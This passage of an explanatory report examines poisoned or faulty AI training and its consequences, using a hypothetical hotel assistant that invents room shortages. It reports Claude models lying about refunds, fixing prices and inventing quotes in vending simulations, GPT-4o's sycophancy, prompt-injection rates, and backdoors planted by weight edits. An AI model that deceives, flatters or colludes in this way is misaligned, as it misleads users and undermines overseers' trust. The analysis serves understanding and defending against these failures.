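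Anthropic doesn't say when or how it discovered the fault, except that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect its models. A training environment is usually a simulated task in which the model practises and earns rewards, so the fault may not have been in a fixed set of examples of the kind Ye and colleagues describe. Anthropic also writes that the training "contributed", so the fault may have had other causes too.

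The explanation comes in a passage about Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Its maker, Andon Labs, had already reported that several Claude models lied about paying refunds and formed price cartels in this test. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) includes Opus 4.6, which came before Opus 4.7, among these models. Either Opus 4.6 had similar training or the behaviour had more than one source.

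Andon Labs no longer found lying in Opus 4.8, and found no power-seeking. The model still engaged in price-fixing, but less than before. In one run it agreed on prices with its competitors and raised those of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often recognised that it was in a simulation, and when it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so out of fear of consequences. This makes it harder to know how it would behave in a real business.

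Removing the training made Opus 4.8 easier to scam and worse at negotiating, according to Anthropic. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including, in one run, more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 had negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. The table shows the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons.

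| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Some of the gap at the higher setting probably has a different cause. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning there as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects it lost track of things.

In some tests, Opus 4.8 was also less resistant than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which text in a web page or file hijacks an agent that reads it. Without additional safeguards, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 2.34% against Opus 4.7 to 7.03% against Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, and from 0.46% to 7.14% when the model operated a computer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the removed training probably caused the change. Attacks through web pages succeeded less often against Opus 4.8, but the testers had developed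 them against Opus 4.7, which gave the newer model an advantage.

The useful skill and the dishonesty thus came at least partly from the same training, and Anthropic could not delete one and keep the other. It was working on new training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. The behaviour has since partly returned. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five runs of a competitive version of the test. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating. Neither account traces this behaviour to particular training.

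Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and had software summarise them and rate how worrying each one was. An AI investigator then questioned the finished model in about 2,600 sessions. The summarising software ran on Opus 4.7, the model with the fault, and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals conducted half of the interviews. Checks that use the same model could miss the same problems. Anthropic guarded against this by using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, for the other half of the interviews, and the choice of investigator never reversed a significant result.

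### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem came from the reward signals used in its reinforcement learning, not from deliberate poisoning.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

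The update went through four kinds of review. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good test results against the testers' vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

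This is an example of checks that fail together. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, how often users press thumbs-up, and the new training signal rewarded the model for the same thing. A model that had learned to please users too well would do better on the A/B test because of that fault, just as Fernhill's assistant looked better because guests cancelled less often. The experts' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on a list of known problems.

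OpenAI has since made behavioural problems such as dishonesty and an unsuitable personality possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish known limitations with each update. To copy the first measure, Fernhill would only have to decide, before the trial, that a remark about pushiness is a reason to look further.

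The goblins in OpenAI's later models had a related cause, a reward that favoured a harmless-looking habit. In each of these cases, ordinary training practice produced a result that nobody intended.

### Has anyone poisoned a real product?

No one appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker has poisoned the fine-tuning data of a widely used language model. The attack on the data supplier Mercor showed that such companies are targets, but the published account does not mention altered training data.

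Confirmed attacks on older kinds of system show that people poison training data when they can reach it and have something to gain. Google reported in 2018 that spammers had repeatedly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, but Tay would also repeat whatever a user told it to, so it is unclear how much of the behavior it had learned.

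The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the research institute IAPS, points out that victims are reluctant to admit their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise, so the most successful sabotage may never become public. Victims may not know about it either, since backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft notes. But attacks may also be rare because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants passwords can steal them with ordinary malicious software instead of waiting for a company to train and release a model.

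Attackers took this easier route in November 2026, when two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, appeared in PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" here means that the attackers tampered with a program, not that a model learned from bad data. A specialist can find a credential stealer by reading the code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way.

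In *Trained to betray*, published the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run harmful code. The work comes from Microsoft's security researchers and the team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. It establishes that the danger exists, but not that criminals have exploited it.

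An attacker may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that a small direct edit to a capable model's weights can give it a backdoor, and that leading AI agents can detect such edits. An organisation that had checked every training example perfectly could still download a model that someone had edited after training. A hash would catch the edit only if the attacker made it after the hash was published.

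### Models that act, and models that others copy

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody believes it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that a backdoor can affect an agent's planning, tool use, commands, memory and outgoing data. In older models, according to the survey, a backdoor could change only a label or a piece of text.

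When a model is widely used, even a rare fault does damage every day. If 50,000 programmers each give a coding agent 20 tasks a day, and it does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, that adds up to about 100 harmful actions a day.

The harm from each action depends mainly on what the organisation lets the agent do. If Fernhill's assistant can only suggest a cancellation for a clerk to confirm, a fault wastes some of the clerk's time. If it can cancel bookings and issue refunds itself, the same fault costs money. An agent that can install software on a company's computers could give an outsider control of them. Giving a deployed model a new permission can therefore make a minor fault serious without any change to the model, and the tests from its release would not cover the new situation.

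A fault in a model can spread beyond the organisation that made the model when other companies build on it. Suppose Fernhill publishes its model, 30 companies build products on it, and ten more companies build on each of those products. The fault could then reach 330 more products, because fine-tuning on clean data will not necessarily remove it and the companies may not test for it. Each company can truthfully record that the model came from a respectable firm and passed a long list of tests, but they are all relying on the same tests.

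Companies can also copy a model's behaviour without its weights, by training another model on its answers. Fernhill's assistant will have written thousands of polite, well-formed conversations in which it claims that only two rooms are left. If Fernhill adds these logs to its next training set, or sells them, it passes the behaviour on, as its supplier did.

### Withdrawing a model

A model is easiest to withdraw when its developer runs it on its own computers. OpenAI started releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's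 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fast withdrawal left many people exposed for days.

OpenAI could do this because the fault was obvious and the earlier version, which did not have it, was still available. A developer might not learn of a backdoor until months later, after several updates. It would then have to go back to the last version trained without the bad batch, which it can identify only if it has recorded which data went into each version. That version may be a year old, have security problems that later updates fixed, and lack features that customers now depend on.

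No one can recall a model that other people have downloaded. A publisher can remove the file, issue a warning and offer a replacement, but existing copies keep working, and many of their users will never see the warning. Discussing the GPT-4o case, Roetzer, of the Marketing AI Institute, said that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back". Fernhill could write to the 30 companies if it had asked for contact details with each download, but it would have no way of reaching the other 300.

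Stopping the model does not undo what it has done. If an agent has run an attacker's program, its operator has to treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and access key the agent could reach. Fernhill would have to find the guests who kept a booking because of a false statement, which requires logs showing which model version handled each conversation. It should also keep all conversations from the affected period out of future training data.

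Partial measures are often enough at first. Fernhill could remove the assistant's access to cancellations within minutes and send those requests to a clerk while the rest of the service continues. An organisation that has prepared and tested such a switch can act on a suspicion, rather than waiting for proof as it would if its only option were to shut everything down.

### Who is liable

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, states that software, including AI systems, is a product. The 1985 rules it replaces left this unclear. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would cover Fernhill's assistant.

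Under these rules, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. Fernhill counts as the manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own name. It would be liable even if it had vetted the supplier and screened every example. If an attacker had deliberately poisoned the data, that would not reduce what Fernhill owed the victim.

The directive is also narrower in that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. A guest who paid for an unwanted room has lost only money, so the directive doesn't help. A guest who had an allergic reaction after the assistant wrongly promised that a dish contained no nuts would have a better case. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a wrong answer makes the software defective, because the directive's preamble excludes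 mere information.

The guest who kept the room could turn to consumer law, which forbids traders to mislead customers about availability. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a travel agency that had wrongly advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had broken their contracts with the agency, but the court held that the agency's care to get the claim right made no difference to whether it was misleading. A hotel whose assistant invents a shortage of rooms would be in a similar position. The hotel would then try to recover its losses from Fernhill, and the outcome would depend on their contract.

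A claimant under the directive must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is hard with a model whose workings nobody can read, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Those rules could in time include the AI Act's data duties. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely.

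A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Fernhill's defence would be unlikely to succeed, because an ordinary truthfulness test would have exposed the fault.

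A backdoor that no existing audit could find is a harder case, because the manufacturer would argue that the defence exists for exactly such defects. But in 1995, under the old rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the equivalent defence to a company whose mineral-water bottle had exploded. The industry knew that reused glass bottles could have hairline cracks, so it did not matter that no inspection could find every one. Developers likewise know that fine-tuning data can contain poison they cannot detect. If courts follow the same reasoning, a manufacturer will not be able to rely on the defence just because no audit could have found the backdoor.

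Other companies in the chain may share the liability. If the model that Fernhill started from was already defective, the business that supplied it is liable too, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The data supplier's liability is less certain, because a set of training conversations might count as a component of the product or only as information. Developers who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, so if the fault came from a volunteer project's model, an injured guest could claim only from Fernhill.

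## What happens to public trust

When people learn that a company has released a compromised model, they might lose trust in that product, in the company, or in AI products generally. Experiments with other kinds of failure give some support to each of these possibilities. None of the experiments involved deliberately poisoned training data, so their results apply to a poisoned model only by analogy.

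"Trust" can also mean different things, including what people say in surveys, whether they use a system, and whether they believe it. A hotel guest might tell a pollster that she distrusts chatbots, use the hotel's assistant anyway because the reception desk is closed, and believe it when it tells her that only two rooms are left. Her reported trust is low, but she acts as if it were high. If the assistant comes from Fernhill, the imaginary company whose model invents room shortages, it doesn't deserve her trust. Guests would then benefit from trusting it less, although Fernhill would lose money.

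### After people see a machine make mistakes

The best-known evidence about trust in a single product comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies in which people could rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In one study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 practice forecasts, made by the model, by themselves or by both, alongside the true results. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

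The model was the better choice, worth $1.78 on average compared with $1.38. But people who had seen it work and make mistakes were significantly less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in it about 2.5 or 2.6 out of 5, while the groups that had not seen its forecasts rated theirs 3.0 or 3.2. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

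Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both kinds of forecast saw the model do better. These people were still generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it work, though the difference was not statistically significant in one study. The pattern also held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. People can start with this preference and lose it after seeing the algorithm make errors.

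*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), by the same team as the 2015 studies, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A company with a compromised product could presumably win users back by giving them a few settings to adjust, even if it left the fault in place.

Participants in the 2015 study had an easy alternative and saw the correct answer after every forecast. The formula's errors were ordinary inaccuracies, with no attacker or deception involved. People might react more strongly to a poisoned model because somebody meant harm, or less strongly because the company looks like a victim.

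### One failure counts against other systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people hold one system's failure against unrelated systems. In one of its 13 experiments, which involved 3,724 people in total, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

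| Subject of the story and participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 people | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud, 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, no extra information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the algorithms (or people) differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

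Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by showing that people see algorithms as similar to one another. Participants in the last row read a note explaining that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. The remaining difference in that row is not statistically significant. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision.

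The effect is real but modest. In the representative sample, a randomly chosen participant who had read about the algorithm would have about a 60% chance of being more pessimistic than a randomly chosen participant from the other group, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

In a further experiment, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person had failed while helping police in one American county prevent child abuse. They then rated their trust in police in another state who used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the police used an algorithm and 4.02 when they used a person.

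Some of that large gap may have existed before anyone read the story. Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much people trusted the algorithm beforehand, and many people might object to software that predicts child abuse even if it has never failed. The experiment with the note about different contractors is better evidence, because the note would not have changed a general dislike of algorithms.

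It is less clear how much the company itself would suffer. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. They also found that people who read about a failing algorithm rated the risk of another algorithm failing at 5.14, while people who read about a failing brand rated the risk of another brand failing at 4.21. The headline "AI deceives hotel guests" would therefore probably hurt other AI products more than "Fernhill deceives hotel guests" would.

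A customer who hears that one product was compromised sometimes has good reason to worry about others. The state algorithms in the experiments probably had little in common, but products fine-tuned from the same open-weight model, or on the same public dataset, may share a fault. A company can honestly reassure people that its product is different only if it knows which model and data were used in both its own product and the compromised one.

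### When people never learn that the answer was wrong

Most users of a compromised model don't see a correct answer next to the model's. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined trust in that situation. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

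When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model's advice 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. The team treats these last two rates as equivalent, so people couldn't tell good advice from bad, and the higher figure doesn't mean they preferred bad advice.

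The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a trial run got 47% of them right, about what they would have got by guessing. The test was realistic in that people often ask an AI system about things they don't know, but it was artificial in other ways. The participants in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates with little at stake, and five short conversations are a poor substitute for months of daily use. The consent form also warned them that the study involved some deception, which should have made them more careful.

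Participants relied heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In an experiment that compared advisers and included feedback, participants followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from other people 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so a sycophantic model like the withdrawn version of GPT-4o is especially worrying.

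These results are more consistent with the older ones than they seem. In both cases, people lost trust in a machine when they saw it go wrong, but the cases differed in whether people could see the errors. An undiscovered backdoor therefore doesn't reduce trust in the product's maker, and people may go on believing the compromised product for as long as the backdoor stays hidden.

News of a compromise can replace feedback, but only for people who hear it and realise it concerns them. A hotel guest is unlikely to know that the assistant on the hotel's website comes from Fernhill, and even less likely to know which open-weight model Fernhill started from.

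### What opinion surveys can show

Americans already have a poor view of AI in general. In a poll of 2,140 US adults that the research centre AP-NORC conducted in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. Pew Research Center, which offered a middle answer, found 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% in the middle. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

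None of those questions is about trust, but the survey by Bentley University and Gallup comes closer to measuring it. Semafor reports that only 27% of Americans in that survey trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled after two years of improvement.

American figures are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans among the most pessimistic about AI. Most Americans call its current effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

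Yet more than a billion people use AI. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that use had risen in the United States while opinion had worsened. Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* likewise describes people using chatbots more than ever while thinking worse of the technology. People may use a product they distrust because their employer requires it, because it is free and quick, or because they check the answers that matter. Longoni and colleagues point out that people sometimes have no choice, such as over whether a person or an algorithm calculates their unemployment benefit.

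Use can also grow after a well-publicised failure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, and Jones and colleagues cite a count of more than 700 million from later that year. The failure may still have slowed growth, and many users had liked the faulty version.

A survey of general attitudes can't reveal what a poisoning incident did. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so the margin for a change between two such polls is

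$$2.9 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.1$$

points. Suppose that a compromised product has 500,000 American users, and that every one of them turns against AI when the news breaks. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the national figure would move by about 0.2 points. To detect a change that small, each poll would need about 900,000 respondents.

An incident that reached people beyond the product's own users could have a larger effect, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effects of other news. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, with a small change of wording after the first year. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Much else happened between surveys, including arguments about jobs,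 schools and copyright, and the yearly figures don't separate the effects of these events.

A better study would question the same people before and after an incident and include users of a rival product for comparison. Suppose trust in the compromised product falls from 60% to 45%, and trust in the rival falls from 60% to 54%. Subtracting the rival's 6-point fall, as a rough allowance for other news, leaves a 9-point effect. But if people hold one system's failure against others, the incident also caused some of the rival's fall, and the true effect on the compromised product is between 9 and 15 points. Researchers would have to start before anyone knew an incident was coming, for instance by adding a question about trust in particular products to an existing monthly survey.

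### Campaigns to poison AI in public

In 2026, some people began openly trying to poison AI systems as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that they aim to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. One Reddit group gained 46,000 followers between January and August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

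Its best-known success was a joke in which members posted that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a while, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this to people who asked whether he was dead. Someone has apparently corrected it since. Search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so the false claim probably didn't come from a model's training data. The episode shows that people can get a model to repeat a planted claim, which is easier than changing the model itself.

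Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content was clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told the magazine that he expects people to rely less on AI as a source of useful information. The DuckDuckGo episode provides no before-and-after figures to test his forecast.

Protesters can damage public trust even if they fail to alter any model. If enough people read that activists are corrupting chatbots, some will doubt the answers they get. That doubt would be partly justified, since nobody can validate the training data completely, but it would affect companies that screen their data carefully as much as those that don't.

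People who run a covert campaign to slant chatbots' answers want the public to keep trusting chatbots, because a slanted answer is useful to them only if somebody believes it. Anika Collier Navaroli's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to the researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout, an advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* described the aim as priming chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

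### Publishing early or repairing first

A company that discovers its product is compromised has to decide whether to announce the problem at once or fix it first. An early announcement lets users protect themselves, for example by checking past answers or replacing passwords that an agent could reach. It also warns other companies that bought data from the same supplier. If an outsider reveals the problem first, the company has to explain why it stayed silent as well as what went wrong.

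The main argument for waiting is that an announcement can help attackers. Suppose that a fault does *h* units of harm a day while nobody knows about it, that a warning would let users avoid a share *w* of this harm, and that publicity would bring new attacks doing *a* units a day. If the repair takes *T* days, announcing the fault at the start changes the total harm by

$$T\,(a - w h)$$

Announcing early is better whenever *wh* is larger than *a*, however long the repair takes. Fernhill's assistant has no trigger that anyone could exploit, so *a* is close to zero and Fernhill should tell the hotels immediately. A backdoored coding agent does have such a trigger. If one attacker is using it against ten computers a day, a warning that published the trigger would do more harm than good by saving five of those computers but leading to attacks on 50 others.

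The company can often avoid this choice by announcing that a backdoor exists, switching off the dangerous functions and keeping the trigger secret until it has a repair. With an open-weight model, the trigger stays secret for less time, since specialists who know about the backdoor can scan for it themselves. Waiting for a repair also makes little sense for such a model, because the publisher can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

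Uncertainty is another reason to wait, at least briefly, before announcing a problem. Most models that an audit flags may be clean, so announcing every suspicion would produce many false alarms. Some of these would probably make people distrust other companies' products too. A company can warn the customers at greatest risk while it confirms the finding, and tell the public once it has.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

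Most experiments on repairing trust in machines involve robots. Typically, a robot makes a mistake in front of a person and then apologises, explains, denies the mistake or promises to do better. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review with mixed results for all four responses. It also cites an experiment with repeated failures in which none of the four fully restored trust, possibly because the failures came too quickly for trust to recover. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier work in which an apology with an explanation was among the most effective repairs.

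Researchers disagree about whether blaming something else helps. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which the best explanation for the failure was an outside cause and the worst was a lack of integrity. In other studies, accepting responsibility worked better, especially when compared with denial. A company whose supplier delivered poisoned examples could truthfully blame an outside cause. But if it had advertised its data as fully checked, customers might reasonably see the failure as a lack of integrity.

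*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people which chatbot apologies they preferred. In one scenario, a chatbot suggests nursing or teaching to a woman who likes solving problems, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. One apology explained that the suggestion reflected stereotypes in the training data. Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but in this scenario they favoured one that acknowledged the woman's feelings. The study measured preference rather than trust, and every apology came with a successful correction, whereas a compromised model can produce a moving apology and still make the same mistake for the next user.

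Promises are the riskiest way to repair trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust significantly more than an explanation did. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs, and that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. A company that promises clean data after an incident may therefore gain trust for a while, then lose more of it when the next bad example is found.

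Software can screen every fine-tuning example and still miss poisoned ones. After such a screening, a developer may be tempted to say "We have checked all our data." The statement can be literally true, but customers will take it to mean that the data is safe.

In an honest statement, Fernhill would write that software screened all 200,000 examples and that one employee read 1,000 of them. It would also admit that it doesn't know what data went into the original model, and that no test compared the assistant's claims with a hotel's real vacancies. If the managers had drafted that last admission before the release, one of them might have asked for the test.
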